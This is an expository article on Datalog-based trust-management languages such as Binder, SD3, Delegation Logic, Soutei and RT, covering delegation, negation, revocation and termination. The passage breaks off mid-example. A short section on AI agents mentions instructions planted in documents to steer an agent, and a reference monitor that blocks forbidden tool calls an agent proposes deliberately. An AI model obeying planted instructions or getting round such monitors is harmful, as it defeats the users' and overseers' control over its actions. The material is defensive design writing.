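# Datalog-based trust management languages and what they teach about authorizing AI agents

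## Access decisions as logic programs

Trust management is an approach to computer security in which a service decides whether to grant a request by using its own policy and signed statements from many parties, instead of a central list of users. Between 2000 and 2012 researchers designed a series of trust-management languages on top of Datalog, a small language of facts and if-then rules that database researchers had developed in the 1980s. The main ones are SD3, Binder, the RT family, SecPAL and DKAL. In all of them an access policy is a logic program, and a request succeeds if a rule engine can derive the permission from the program and the available statements. Industry adopted few of these languages as designed. In 2026 researchers turned to the same kind of rule to control AI agents.

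### Who is asking, and on whose authority

Before a system grants a request to read a file, it has to establish who is asking, what they want to do, and on whose authority. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) sets out the standard model. A *principal* is anyone or anything that can make a statement or a request: a person, a cryptographic key, a service, a running process. A *reference monitor* is a component outside the requesting program that checks every security-relevant action before it happens. It does this through authentication, which determines who made a statement or request, and authorization, which determines who is trusted to access the resource. The Datalog languages mostly deal with authorization.

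On a single machine the usual tool is an *access control list*, which records for each object which principals may do what to it. Unix file permissions are essentially such a list. *Distributed Trust* (Ioannidis and Keromytis, 2004) explains why lists do badly once a system spans many organisations. An administrator may need an entry for every pair of user and object, so a thousand users and ten thousand files could require ten million entries, which someone must keep current across the network. Lists also give no basis for granting a stranger's request, because even if the system knows exactly who signed it, that name is on no list.

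Trust management lets strangers bring evidence. A *credential* is a statement signed by a principal, such as "Alice is an employee", that others can check and use. The monitor must then decide, in Ioannidis and Keromytis's terms, whether a set of credentials C proves that a request r complies with a local policy P. Most policies will not name the stranger either, so they rely on *delegation*, in which one principal accepts another's statements on some matter or passes on some of its own authority. An online library delegates in the first way when it accepts a university's statements about who is enrolled, and a manager delegates in the second way by letting a deputy approve expenses.

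This leaves open what "prove" means. PolicyMaker, the first trust-management engine (1996), accepted policies written in any programming language that the local machine could interpret safely. *Binder, a Logic-Based Security Language* (DeTreville, 2002) objects that such policies are hard to reason about and put no bound on how long a decision takes. Datalog defines proof much more narrowly.

### From a list to a rule

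An access control list translates directly into Datalog as a series of *facts*:

```
can(alice, read, handbook).
can(bob, read, handbook).
```

Here `can` is a *predicate*, the name of a relation, and `alice`, `read` and `handbook` are constants. A list for a company of five thousand people has five thousand such lines. One *rule* does the same job:

```
can(X, read, handbook) :- in(X, staff).
```

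The sign `:-` means "if" and separates the rule's head, on the left, from its body, on the right. The capital letter marks `X` as a *variable*, a placeholder for any constant. The rule lets anyone in the group `staff` read the handbook. When the company hires somebody, an administrator adds a fact about employment without changing the handbook's policy.

Groups contain other groups, though, and this is where a language needs recursion. Take five facts and two rules:

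```
member(alice, compilers).
member(bob, research).
subgroup(compilers, engineering).
subgroup(engineering, staff).
subgroup(research, staff).

in(X, G) :- member(X, G).
in(X, G) :- in(X, H), subgroup(H, G).
```

The comma in the last rule means "and". Direct members of a group are in it, and anyone in a group H is also in every group that has H as a subgroup. The second rule is recursive, since `in` occurs on both sides.

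To evaluate the program, an engine looks for ways to replace the variables by constants so that everything in a rule's body is already among the known facts. Whenever it finds one, it adds the head. It does this in rounds:

| Round | New facts |
|---|---|
| 1 | `in(alice, compilers)`, `in(bob, research)` |
| 2 | `in(alice, engineering)`, `in(bob, staff)` |
| 3 | `in(alice, staff)` |
| 4 | none |

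In round 1 only the first rule can fire, because there are no `in` facts yet for the second to use. After that, the second rule derives the new facts, one level of nesting per round. Round 4 adds nothing, so the engine stops with ten facts, five original and five derived.

Those ten facts are the *least fixed point* of the program. *Modern Datalog*, Krötzsch's lecture notes on the current language, defines the term. Let $D$ be the set of given facts, and let $T_P(S)$ be the set of facts that the rules of program $P$ derive in one step from a set of facts $S$. The computation starts with $S_0 = D$ and repeats $S_{i+1} = T_P(S_i) \cup D$ until $S_{i+1} = S_i$. The final set is a fixed point because another round leaves it unchanged.

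The set of ten facts is the *least* fixed point because every other set that contains the given facts and satisfies the rules also contains these ten. This matters for access control because adding `in(mallory, staff)` to the set would violate no rule, but the least fixed point excludes it because nothing supports Mallory's membership. Each fact in the least fixed point has a proof tree, with given facts at the leaves and a rule at each step. An auditor can read the tree for `in(alice, staff)`, which runs through `engineering` and `compilers` back to Alice's direct membership.

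### Why evaluation ends

The program mentions six constants, so a two-place predicate can yield at most 6 × 6 = 36 facts. Every round except the last adds at least one fact, so evaluation has to stop. It stops even if the data is circular. If an administrator mistakenly adds `subgroup(staff, compilers)`, Bob ends up in `compilers` and `engineering` as well, and then the engine finds no more new facts.

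The same argument works in general. With d constants, a predicate with k arguments has at most d^k possible facts, and a rule with v variables can match in at most d^v ways. For a fixed program, k and v are fixed, so the total work is polynomial in the number of facts. The bound is loose (the example derives 5 of its 36 possible facts). If the policy can also grow, so can the exponents, and Krötzsch gives the worst case as exponential.

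What the argument needs is that rules never manufacture new constants. Datalog has no function symbols, which are devices for building one term out of another, and a single rule shows what would happen if it did:

```
in(deputy(X), G) :- in(X, G).
```

If function symbols were allowed, a rule could make every member's deputy a member, and an engine would derive membership for Alice's deputy, then the deputy's deputy, and so on forever. *What You Always Wanted to Know About Datalog* (Ceri, Gottlob and Tanca, 1989), the classic survey, notes that it is undecidable whether a program with function symbols has a finite result. The order of rules and conditions is irrelevant in Datalog, but it matters in Prolog, the general-purpose language whose syntax Datalog shares. Prolog works backwards from a question and tries rules in the order the programmer wrote them. One of the survey's examples, a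 two-rule program about cousins, sends a Prolog interpreter into infinite recursion when its rules and conditions are reordered.

Every query a monitor runs must finish, because the requester is waiting and the action must not run in the meantime. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) gives this as one reason for writing rules about AI agents in Datalog.

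There is another way to let infinity in, and it looks harmless:

```
can(X, read, D) :- public(D).
```

The rule lets anyone read a public document, but `X` occurs in the head and nowhere in the body, so an engine listing the answers would have to list every conceivable reader. It could consider only names that occur in the data, but then, as Krötzsch points out, mentioning a name in a seemingly unrelated place changes the result. A person could become a permitted reader by appearing on a list of blocked accounts. The usual solution is to require *safe rules*, whose variables pass a syntactic test that guarantees finitely many answers. In plain Datalog, every variable in the head must also occur in the body, so adding `account(X)` to the body above makes the rule safe. Languages that compare dates or file paths need more elaborate tests.

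### What a missing fact can do

Plain Datalog is *monotonic*, meaning that adding statements never removes a conclusion. Under the handbook rule, `can(X, read, handbook) :- in(X, staff)`, Alice can still read the handbook no matter what facts are added to the database. DeTreville considered this the right property for a distributed system, because a requester can never gain access by withholding a credential. However, revoking a certificate means making a new statement that removes an old conclusion. A monotonic language cannot express this, so revocation needs some mechanism outside the logic. One of his suggestions was to give every statement an expiry date.

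Suppose Carol asks for the handbook. None of the ten facts mentions her. Strictly, nothing follows about whether she is on the staff, but a monitor has to answer, and it refuses. In doing so it makes the *closed-world assumption*: it treats whatever it cannot derive as false. Ceri and colleagues stress that this is a principle that one may or may not adopt, and no law of logic. In plain Datalog it operates only at the very end, when the monitor turns "not derived" into "no". A language with negation lets rules use the same assumption as a premise:

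```
escort(X) :- in_building(X), not in(X, staff).
```

If Carol is in the building, the lack of a staff record is now a reason to assign her an escort. An error in the records might embarrass her but would do the company little harm.

Now put "not" into the rule that grants access:

```
can(X, read, handbook) :- in(X, staff), not suspended(X).
```

If the personnel office has issued `suspended(bob)`, the engine derives the same five memberships as before and then applies the new rule, so Alice gets the handbook and Bob doesn't. If the engine runs again without `suspended(bob)`, Bob gets the handbook, even though nobody has vouched for him in the meantime. The fact could be missing because the monitor lost it, because the personnel server was down, or because Bob was carrying the credentials and didn't present that one. The program is no longer monotonic, since removing a fact can now grant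 access. It therefore fails the standard of Lampson and colleagues, who wanted the failure of an untrusted part to sometimes deny access that should have been granted, but never to grant access that should have been denied.

A policy author could write `in_good_standing(X)` instead of `not suspended(X)`. A missing fact then locks Bob out, which is safe, but somebody has to issue and renew a statement of good standing for every employee. A separate denial rule, `deny(X) :- suspended(X)`, still depends on the suspension reaching the monitor. Many systems use *deny-overrides*, a convention by which a derived denial beats any derived permission, but if the suspension doesn't reach the monitor, no denial is derived and Bob reads the handbook. Negation is much safer inside a denial. One of the rules by Palumbo and colleagues denies a call to a protected service if the call has *no* recorded approval,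 so a lost approval blocks the call.

Negation can also leave a program without a definite answer. Consider a rule for a firm that audits its staff in pairs:

```
auditor(X) :- paired(X, Y), not auditor(Y).
```

Suppose a rule makes a person an auditor if they are paired with someone who is not one, and Alice and Bob are paired with each other. If neither is an auditor, the rule makes both of them auditors, but then neither meets its condition. The rule is satisfied if exactly one of them is an auditor, but it doesn't determine which. An engine that works through the cases one at a time would pick whichever it reached first, and an access decision should not depend on that order.

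The standard remedy is *stratified negation*, which arranges predicates in layers so that none depends on its own negation. The predicate in a rule's head must be in a layer at least as high as every predicate the rule uses positively, and strictly higher than every predicate it negates. The engine completes each layer before starting the next, so a fact that is absent when it evaluates "not" cannot be added later. Stratification rules out the auditor rule, because `auditor` would have to be in a higher layer than itself. It allows the suspension rule, with `suspended` in a lower layer than `can`. Evaluation still ends and takes polynomial time for a fixed program. Stratification gives every database exactly one answer, but if Bob's suspension is missing from the database, that answer may still be to let him in.

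### Agents and tool calls

In 2002, principals were mostly people, keys and servers. An *agent*, in the sense relevant from 2025 on, is a language model that acts by proposing *tool calls*, which are requests to run an operation with given arguments, such as sending a particular email to a particular address. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, from its Claude documentation, states that the model emits a structured request but runs nothing itself. Surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation.

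A reference monitor fits naturally in that gap between proposal and execution. *Agenra* (2026), which describes an authorization language for agents, puts one there to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. The agent may propose calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals. An attacker may have planted instructions in a document that the agent read, so the agent's identity is weaker evidence that a call should be allowed than an employee's identity would be. The monitor may also need to determine which user the agent is working for and what material influenced the call.

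### Four questions

The designers of these languages faced four questions. The first was how authority passes from one principal to another, given that plain Datalog has no special notation for who asserted a fact. The second was what an engine can still decide once policies need dates, amounts of money and file paths, which bring back the infinite sets that the counting argument excludes. The third was where "not" may appear, and who should bear the harm when a statement is missing. The fourth was who can write the rules. DeTreville himself worried that Binder might make it too easy to build a complex and incorrect policy. Krötzsch reports that conclusive evidence seems to be missing for the old hope that people find logic intrinsically easier to understand than other notations.

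## 2000–2002: Delegation Logic, SD3 and Binder

Plain Datalog has no notation for who asserted a fact. A service that accepts statements from strangers needs one, because "Alice is an employee" carries much more weight coming from the personnel office than from Alice. The trust management systems of 1996 to 1999 kept track of who issued each statement, but they limited what a statement could be about.

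### PolicyMaker, KeyNote and SPKI/SDSI

In the mid-1990s a certificate typically tied a public key to a name. Under X.509, the main standard, official certifying authorities issued such certificates, while users of the email encryption program PGP signed them for one another. Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy (1996), in *Decentralized Trust Management*, pointed out that an application needs to know whether to trust a key for some purpose, such as ordering supplies, and that a name doesn't settle this. Each application therefore had its own code to look up what a named person was allowed to do, and an error there could be as dangerous as one in matching keys to names.

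Their system, PolicyMaker, attached keys directly to actions. Each assertion has a source, one or more keys that receive authority from it, and a *filter*, which is a program that accepts or rejects a description of the proposed action. A request succeeds if a chain of assertions leads from the service's own policy to the requesting key and every filter on the chain accepts. In one example, a company takes purchase orders of up to $1,000,000 if at least three directors sign. Its policy gives a security key authority to act for the company. An assertion signed with that key sets the dollar limit and the three-signature requirement, and the personnel office uses its own key to certify the four directors. An order for $800,000 signed by three of them is accepted.

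The two requirements in that example were programs in a restricted version of AWK, a text-processing language. According to Ioannidis and Keromytis, assertions post their approvals on a shared "blackboard" but cannot erase any, and the engine may run an assertion several times as other approvals appear. Whether a set of such programs proves compliance is undecidable in general. Even some natural special cases are NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every instance. PolicyMaker's designers built a checker that runs in polynomial time, but they guarantee its answers only for monotonic assertions.

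KeyNote (1999) replaced the arbitrary programs with one small language without loops. An assertion names an authorizer, the licensees who receive authority, and conditions on the request, such as a file name. The licensees can be a combination, such as the chief executive, or all three vice-presidents together, or any five of ten board members. An assertion in the middle of a chain can restrict the authority it passes on but cannot enlarge it, a property now called *attenuation*. The OpenBSD operating system used KeyNote for several years to decide which encrypted network connections to accept.

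KeyNote cannot directly express a policy as ordinary as a student discount. *Delegation Logic* (Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum, 2003) gives the example of a bookshop that wants to offer 15% off to students of a nearby university. KeyNote's conditions apply only to the request, and a policy must identify its licensees by key, so the shop cannot write "anyone who is a student". The shop could delegate the discount to the university, which would delegate it to each student, but the university would then have to sign a new certificate for every student and every offer in town. The university could instead create a key that stands for all students, but it would need further keys for graduate students and for faculty, and shops would need some other system to find out which key stands for which group.

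SPKI/SDSI, a merger of two proposals, handles the bookshop example better. In SDSI, each key has its own set of names and can define a name using another key's names, so a shop's `discount` group can consist of everyone in a university's `students` group. SPKI adds certificates that grant permissions, such as reading and writing files under one directory of a server, and describes those permissions with *tags*. But the two halves use different kinds of certificate, and Li and colleagues found that a policy still could not require someone to be both a student and a member of a professional society, or say that a doctor may open the records of her own patients. Tags also cause a problem when an engine chains two certificates, because it has to compute the overlap of their tags. Howell showed that some overlaps have no finite description as a tag, and his specification treats these as empty.

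DeTreville adds that, because an SPKI issuer can only pass on a permission it holds, a motor vehicle department that licenses drivers must itself be a licensed driver. He also criticises KeyNote because its proofs are linear chains. This is a little too strong, since thresholds let several chains meet, as Li and colleagues note. But he is right that a KeyNote proof cannot first establish some other fact, such as who someone's boss is, and then build on it.

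### Delegation Logic

Feigenbaum, who had worked on both PolicyMaker and KeyNote, then designed Delegation Logic with Li and Grosof. It extends Datalog with an issuer for every statement and built-in forms of delegation. They wanted policies like the bookshop's to take one line. They also wanted policy writers to be able to compute everything that a set of policies and credentials implies and compare it with what they intended. KeyNote defines only how to answer a single request, whereas a Datalog program has an overall meaning, its least fixed point, which is the set of all facts the program implies.

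One of their examples concerns a shop that approves orders from customers with good credit. With names shortened, the policy is:

```
shop says approve(U) if shop says rating(U, good).
shop delegates rating(U, R)^2 to bank.
bank says rating(U, good)
    if threshold(2, [card_w, card_x, card_y]) says sound(U).
```

The operator `says` marks a statement with the principal who made it. The first two lines are the shop's policy, and the third is a credential signed by the bank. The bank rates a customer good if two of the three card companies on its list vouch for the account. Carl places an order and sends statements from `card_x` and `card_y`. The shop derives that the bank rates him good, adopts that rating because of the second line, and approves the order. David sends statements from `card_y` and `card_z`. Only one of these companies is on the bank's list, so the shop declines.

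The `^2` in the second line is a delegation depth. It lets the bank rely on one further party for its ratings, but that party may not rely on another. SPKI's designers had considered numeric depth limits but chose to allow either unlimited re-delegation or none. They argued that nobody can predict the right depth, because someone will always need one more step, for instance to set up a temporary key for a laptop. They also thought limiting depth achieves little if a principal can still delegate to any number of others.

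Li and colleagues answered that the laptop example supports numeric depth limits. If a company wants its staff to delegate to their own temporary keys but not to their friends, depth 2 comes close, whereas a yes-or-no system has to allow unlimited re-delegation. They admitted that an employee could still use the extra step to delegate to a friend. They also found a way to limit breadth. Suppose Alice wants Bob to share a document only with members of one organisation. She delegates access jointly to Bob and a newly made key, uses the new key to sign a single statement approving anyone whom Carl certifies as a member, and then discards the private key. Bob can now delegate as he likes, but his delegations take effect only for members.

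To run a policy, an engine first translates it into an ordinary logic program built around the predicate `holds(issuer, statement, length)`. A statement has length 1 when its issuer makes it directly, and every delegation step adds one. The bank's rating of Carl becomes `holds(bank, rating(carl, good), 1)`, and under its delegation the shop accepts anything from the bank with length 1 or 2. (Datalog forbids function symbols, which `rating(carl, good)` appears to use, but the translation never nests one statement inside another, so the number of terms stays finite.) A principal can evade the depth limit by restating someone else's judgement as its own, a weakness that SecPAL's designers later took up.

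*A Logic-based Knowledge Representation for Authorization with Delegation* (Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum), the first report on Delegation Logic, treated negation and conflicts between authorities as central issues alongside delegation. D1LP, the version with the delegation features described above, is monotonic and leaves both out. As a result, if a policy requires the agreement of an accountant and a manager, someone who holds both jobs can satisfy it alone. Li, Grosof and Feigenbaum say that keeping the two groups separate would require non-monotonic features.

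DeTreville also objected that Delegation Logic fixed the meaning of delegation, so users could not define their own variants in rules.

### SD3 and certified evaluation

An engine that translates policies, counts delegation steps and searches for proofs is a substantial program, and a bug anywhere in it could let an intruder in. SD3, a trust management system (Jim, 2001), is designed to work without having to trust its evaluator. The evaluator constructs a proof with each answer, and a small separate checker checks the proof before the system returns the answer. If the proof is wrong, the system reports an error. Jim called this *certified evaluation*.

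The proof that Alice is a member of the staff, which uses three facts and two rules, shows why the checker can be so small. The evaluator has to choose which rules to try and in what order to find the proof, and for a large policy it may use indexes, caches and other optimisations. The checker only has to confirm that `member(alice, compilers)` and the two subgroup facts are among the given facts, and that each later step results from a rule when constants replace its variables. It does no searching and doesn't depend on how the evaluator found the proof.

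This takes the evaluator, with all its optimisations, out of the code that must be correct for a grant to be legitimate. The checker and the code that verifies signatures remain, and so does the policy, since a flawless proof from a bad rule is still a proof. Certified evaluation is also one-sided. If the evaluator overlooks a proof, the checker has nothing to inspect and the system turns away someone it should have admitted. That is the direction in which Lampson and colleagues wanted an untrusted part to fail. (Engineers have since built evaluators that they verify by machine once, in advance, instead of checking every answer.)

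SD3 also retrieves certificates automatically. PolicyMaker and KeyNote do not, so if a request arrives with all but one of the credentials it needs, the engine will neither identify the missing one nor fetch it. *Policy-Directed Certificate Retrieval* (Gunter and Jim, 1998) had argued that the component that verifies a policy should direct the search for certificates. When the verifier reaches a rule that depends on the registrar's list of students, it can use that rule to determine what to request and from whom. A separate retrieval service would have to guess which certificates were needed or fetch them all.

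Jim's example application was a secure version of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into addresses. DNS suits a recursive language with retrieval because responsibility for names passes from a root down through a series of servers, and a client can establish a server's authority over a name only by following the delegations one at a time. The client should accept a record only from a server with that authority.

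In *Certificate Linking and Caching for Logical Trust* (2017), Cao, Thummala and colleagues still described finding and assembling the relevant certificates as a key barrier to using logic for trust decisions. In their system, SAFE, each certificate contains links to the others that support it. A requester sends one link, and the service follows it to collect the relevant certificates from a shared store.

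DeTreville criticized SD3 for allowing only facts in its certificates. A university could certify that Carol is a student, but it could not send out the rule "anyone the registrar lists is a student" for others to apply.

### Binder: statements that travel

Binder, DeTreville's own language, allows both facts and rules in certificates, and adds very little else to Datalog. It has no built-in delegation and no thresholds. He illustrates the value of ordinary rules with a policy that lets an employee read a document if the employee's boss approves:

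```
can(P, read, plan) :-
    employee(P, bigco), boss(B, P), approves(B, P, read, plan).

employee(john, bigco).
boss(fred, john).
approves(fred, john, read, plan).
```

The engine matches `P` with John and `B` with Fred, finds all three conditions among the facts, and derives `can(john, read, plan)`. An approval from Grace would not help, because there is no fact `boss(grace, john)`. The variable `B` is important because it links the approver to the requester. DeTreville shows that SPKI's tags cannot contain such a variable, and that KeyNote and PolicyMaker would have to encode the whole boss relation in a condition on the request.

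In the plain Datalog program so far, anyone who can add a fact can approve on Fred's behalf. A single shared program would also not work across organisations, because they would have to agree on who maintains it. Binder therefore gives each party its own *context*, a program with its own facts and rules, and a pair of cryptographic keys for that context. The private key signs the statements that the context exports. The public key verifies them and also serves as the context's name, so nobody needs a global directory.

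When a service imports a certificate, Binder attaches the signer's key to the statement. If BigCo's personnel office has the key `k_big` (real keys are much longer) and exports `employee(john, bigco)`, the service ends up with

```
k_big says employee(john, bigco).
```

By itself this does nothing. The service's policy mentions `employee(P, bigco)`, and a statement by `k_big` is a different thing until the service adds a rule that connects them:

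```
employee(X, bigco) :- k_big says employee(X, bigco).
```

Binder expresses trust only through rules like that one. This rule covers one predicate and one company, so `k_big` can decide who works at BigCo but not who may read the plan. If Mallory signs `can(mallory, read, plan)` and sends it to the service, the service will record it as Mallory's statement and never use it.

The key after "says" can also be a variable, which closes the gap in the boss policy. If the service keeps a list of its managers' keys, it can look up the boss's key and then demand an approval under that key:

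```
can(P, read, plan) :-
    employee(P, bigco), boss(B, P), key(B, K),
    K says approves(P, read, plan).
```

### The two import rules

Binder has one way to import facts and another to import rules. A context can export any fact it holds or can derive, unless the fact is already a quotation. The receiver prefixes the fact with the signer's key, as in the example of John's employment.

Importing a rule takes more care. Suppose a certificate signed by `k_big` contains "anyone who works for BigCo Labs works for BigCo". The receiver attaches the signer's key to the head of the rule and also to every condition that has no key yet:

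```
k_big says employee(X, bigco) :- k_big says employee(X, labs).
```

The key on the head means that the rule can only produce further statements by `k_big`, so a context can safely accept rules even from strangers. The key on the condition preserves the rule's meaning. Without it, the rule would use the receiver's own definition of an employee of the labs, which may differ from the one BigCo's personnel office intended. A condition that already quotes another key stays unchanged.

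For the engine, "says" needs no new logic. DeTreville translates it into an extra argument, with a special constant `null` for local statements:

| Binder | Datalog |
|---|---|
| `employee(john, bigco)` | `employee(null, john, bigco)` |
| `k_big says employee(john, bigco)` | `employee(k_big, john, bigco)` |

Known results about Datalog then apply, including the guarantee that evaluation finishes in polynomial time. DeTreville limits this guarantee to the statements a context holds at a given moment and excludes future communication.

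The translation also shows why Binder limits quoting to one level. A Binder statement cannot have the form "A says B says p", and a context cannot import a statement that is already a quotation. Each level of quoting takes one extra argument. Without a limit, contexts could quote each other's quotations and produce new statements forever, just as function symbols allow endless deputies of deputies. DeTreville expected that a language with fully general quoting would soon become undecidable. He suspected that some milder extension would keep the polynomial bound, but didn't have one yet.

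Under this limit, a party who receives a rule cannot re-sign it and send it on, but has to forward the original certificate. He thought this would rarely matter.

### One employee, two routes

DeTreville's main example combines these pieces. John works for BigCo Labs, a subsidiary with its own personnel office and the key `k_lab`. BigCo's personnel office lets the labs' office say who works at the labs, and it counts all lab staff as BigCo employees. A service trusts only BigCo's office to say who works for BigCo. John needs to convince the service that he is a BigCo employee.

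One route goes through headquarters. The labs send a certificate for John to BigCo's personnel office, whose context contains these rules:

```
employee(X, labs)  :- k_lab says employee(X, labs).
employee(X, bigco) :- employee(X, labs).
```

The office derives `employee(john, bigco)`, signs this conclusion and sends it to the service. The service imports it as a statement by `k_big` and accepts it under its own rule, without receiving any information about the labs.

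On the other route, headquarters signs the two rules themselves and the service does the reasoning. After import the rules read:

```
k_big says employee(X, labs)  :- k_lab says employee(X, labs).
k_big says employee(X, bigco) :- k_big says employee(X, labs).
```

John's certificate from the labs now goes straight to the service, which derives the rest:

| Statement at the service | Where it comes from |
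|---|---|
| `k_lab says employee(john, labs)` | certificate from the labs |
| `k_big says employee(john, labs)` | first imported rule |
| `k_big says employee(john, bigco)` | second imported rule |
| `employee(john, bigco)` | the service's own rule |

In the third line, the service establishes that headquarters "says" something about John, although headquarters may never have heard of him. Headquarters signed a rule, and that rule together with the labs' certificate commits it to the conclusion.

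Both routes use the same service policy and end with the same fact. On the first, BigCo's personnel office must process and sign something for every person the labs hire. On the second, it signs two certificates once and can then be offline, but it has to reveal how it is organised. SD3 rules out the second route by restricting certificates to facts.

### What monotonicity buys, and how to revoke

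Binder has no negation, so it is monotonic, and John can't gain anything by hiding a certificate. DeTreville points out that monotonicity also lets a service send its policy to the client and have the client find the proof, which takes work off a busy server and makes it harder to overwhelm. The client may have only a fraction of the service's information, but nothing else in the service's database can invalidate the client's proof.

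The price is revocation: if the labs dismiss John, no statement of theirs can cancel his certificate. DeTreville studied three ways around this.

Expiry dates are the simplest. Each statement carries a period of validity, and when that period ends, every context drops the statement and all conclusions that depend on it. This requires no communication, but John can still get in until the date arrives. Shorter periods shorten that delay, but the labs must sign new certificates more often.

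A rule can instead demand fresh evidence. With a condition such as `fresh employee(X, labs)`, the service needs a new derivation for each use, so it may have to contact the labs while John waits. In a more general version, each rule would specify how old a certificate may be, so a service could accept older certificates for access to the handbook than for access to the payroll.

The last option is to look up shared state. Each statement would have a value, "valid", which its issuer can set to false, and a rule could refer to that value directly. DeTreville called such support for state problematical. It takes the language outside the logic, and a lookup that returns an old value brings back the delay it was supposed to remove, unless the rule also requires a fresh value.

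PolicyMaker's designers had already found a way to fit revocation into a monotonic system. In Blaze and colleagues' scheme, an issuer grants authority jointly to a person's key and to the key of a revocation service, which regularly broadcasts certificates that only keys in good standing satisfy. Ioannidis and Keromytis call the result a "certificate of non-revocation". As with the statement of good standing for Bob, a missing broadcast locks people out but lets nobody in. The same is true of Binder's freshness condition if the labs don't respond. All of these schemes trade availability for safety, and all leave a window between John's dismissal and the moment the service can detect it.

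### Too weak or too strong

DeTreville acknowledged that he did not know whether Binder would work well for large policies. He had written only small Binder programs, mostly translations of other security languages, and ran them by converting them to Prolog.

His worry that Binder was too weak was mainly about actions and state. For example, a film distributor might let a customer play a film twice after paying $5. Binder can express who the customer is, but it can't record that the customer has paid or has used one of the two plays, and a monotonic logic has no natural way to make a permission run out. Permissions with limited uses came up again in 2026, for AI agents. He also thought that spelling out every trust relationship might make long policies tedious.

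He also had the opposite worry, that people would find it too easy to write complicated and wrong policies. He suggested that experts use Binder to define a small set of predicates for each application, and that everyone else write policies using only those. These restricted vocabularies would still work together because they would all be defined in Binder.

In July 2004 the developers of Soutei, a trust management system then in preparation, searched the web for Binder and found many links to the paper but no real applications or implementations. They reported this in Soutei's *Authorization and Role-Based Access control. Survey and notes*, but still chose Binder as their basis.

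### Soutei

Soutei's developers paid close attention to small mistakes that could have serious consequences, and they had found one in KeyNote's handling of numbers. If a policy converts a user number from text and the conversion fails, KeyNote uses 0 without reporting an error. An example in KeyNote's specification gives user 0 full access, so a stray hyphen after the number 65535 would turn someone with no rights into an administrator.

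Binder has a trap of this kind as well, which it inherited from Prolog. A capital letter marks a variable:

```
can(K, read, plan) :- key(alice, K).
can(K, read, plan) :- key(Alice, K).
```

The first rule admits the holder of Alice's key. The second capitalizes her name, which makes `Alice` a variable, so it admits every key on file. The rule is legal, so no engine would report an error. In Soutei every variable starts with a question mark, so `Alice` is always a name. Soutei's developers didn't claim that this prevents all such errors, and they also planned offline checks of each policy.

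Their main addition to the logic was `neq`, which holds if two values differ. It lets a policy treat requests outside business hours differently from requests during them. Because `neq` is a mild form of negation, the developers had to make sure that it could not undermine monotonicity. The compiler works out where each variable's possible values come from. Both arguments of `neq` must have values fully known when the query starts, either because the application supplies them, such as the time or the requester's network address, or because the policy lists them as its own facts. The compiler rejects the rule if either value depends on somebody else's assertions, which the engine may have to fetch over a network that may be down.

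This is stricter than monotonicity requires. Once two values are known, no further statement can change whether they differ. Comparing a variable that has no value yet is risky because the outcome could depend on how far the engine has got. The advantage of Soutei's stricter test is that the compiler can apply it in advance, so an administrator learns about the problem when she installs the policy rather than when a request comes in.

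Disequality is enough for the kind of rule that D1LP could not enforce, where two *different* people must agree:

```
may(ledger, write) :-
    officer(?a), officer(?b), neq(?a, ?b),
    ?a says approve(ledger), ?b says approve(ledger).
```

The compiler accepts this when the policy itself lists the officers' keys, but not when a remote personnel office names the officers. That restriction matters in a language meant to rely on other people's statements.

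Administrators can also use `neq` to block someone. They add a condition to the topmost rule that the requester's address must differ from, say, 10.10.1.127, and it takes effect at once for every chain of delegation that starts from that rule. The policy stays monotonic because they are editing a local rule, not adding a statement that cancels an old one. For individual users, Soutei's documentation suggests a rule with two conditions: the administrator's certificate must grant access, and a trusted directory must list the user as valid. Deleting the directory entry then revokes the certificate, and if the directory doesn't respond, the rule grants no access.

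Soutei also interprets "says" differently from Binder. Binder copies other people's rules into the local context and attaches keys to them. In Soutei, "A says p" means that p follows from A's own assertions, so the engine searches A's context for a proof without copying anything.

The developers demonstrated the system in June 2005 together with the US Navy's single sign-on service. Their test policies for a Navy data service had two channels. Internal clients and one named outsider could use the first. The second had a single rule that left every decision to its administrator, Dean, who could grant access, or the right to grant it, by signing assertions.

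## 2001–2003: The RT family and delegation by role

The bookshop that offers students 15% off has so far dealt with a single university. Even then, passing permissions from key to key was awkward. A key that stands for all students also works poorly for student IDs, because an ID signed with that key only gives the student the group's authority and can't include her department or year. If the shop now wants to serve students from every university in the country, it also has to accept IDs from universities it has never heard of.

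*Design of a Role-based Trust-management Framework* (Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, 2002) has a solution. The shop accepts student IDs from any certified university and leaves the certifying to an accrediting board. This is *attribute-based delegation*: the shop gives authority to strangers because of what others have certified about them. Binder can express it too, with a variable in front of `says`:

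```
student(X) :- university(K), K says student(X).
```

DeTreville presented Binder at the same conference. A Binder certificate may contain any Datalog rule, whereas an RT credential always comes from one principal and defines one *role*, a named set of principals. Li and colleagues had found Delegation Logic inconvenient because its statements have an issuer but no uniform place for the person they are about. RT credentials identify both, which later made the credentials easier to find.

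### Four kinds of credential

RT0, the smallest language in the RT family, dates from 2001. In RT0, `epub.student` is EPub's `student` role, and only EPub can define who is in it. If EPub issues several credentials for the role, it includes everyone who qualifies under any of them. RT0 represents groups, job titles, attributes and permissions as roles. For instance, the permission to read a file is the set of principals who may read it, and a request succeeds if the requester is in that set.

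There are four forms of credential. In the translation, `member(a, r, Z)` means that Z belongs to a's role r.

| Form | Credential | Datalog |
|---|---|---|
| Member | `a.r <- d` | `member(a, r, d).` |
| Inclusion | `a.r <- b.s` | `member(a, r, Z) :- member(b, s, Z).` |
| Linked role | `a.r <- a.s.t` | `member(a, r, Z) :- member(a, s, X), member(X, t, Z).` |
| Intersection | `a.r <- b.s ∩ c.t` | `member(a, r, Z) :- member(b, s, Z), member(c, t, Z).` |

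A member credential names one principal. With an inclusion, a accepts everyone b has put into a certain role. A linked role extends this to a class of issuers. For each X in a's role s, a accepts the members of X's role t. An intersection requires membership in two or more roles.

### Alice's discount

EPub, a fictitious web publisher, gives a discount to anyone who is both a student and a preferred customer. It lets its parent company, EOrg, choose the preferred customers, and EOrg has chosen the members of IEEE, an engineering society. ABU is the accrediting board. Eight credentials support Alice's claim:

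```
stateU.stuID    <- alice
ieee.member     <- alice
abu.accredited  <- stateU
epub.university <- abu.accredited
eorg.preferred  <- ieee.member
epub.preferred  <- eorg.preferred
epub.student    <- epub.university.stuID
epub.discount   <- epub.preferred ∩ epub.student
```

An engine that works in rounds derives the following:

| Round | New memberships |
|---|---|
| 1 | StateU in `abu.accredited`, Alice in `stateU.stuID`, Alice in `ieee.member` |
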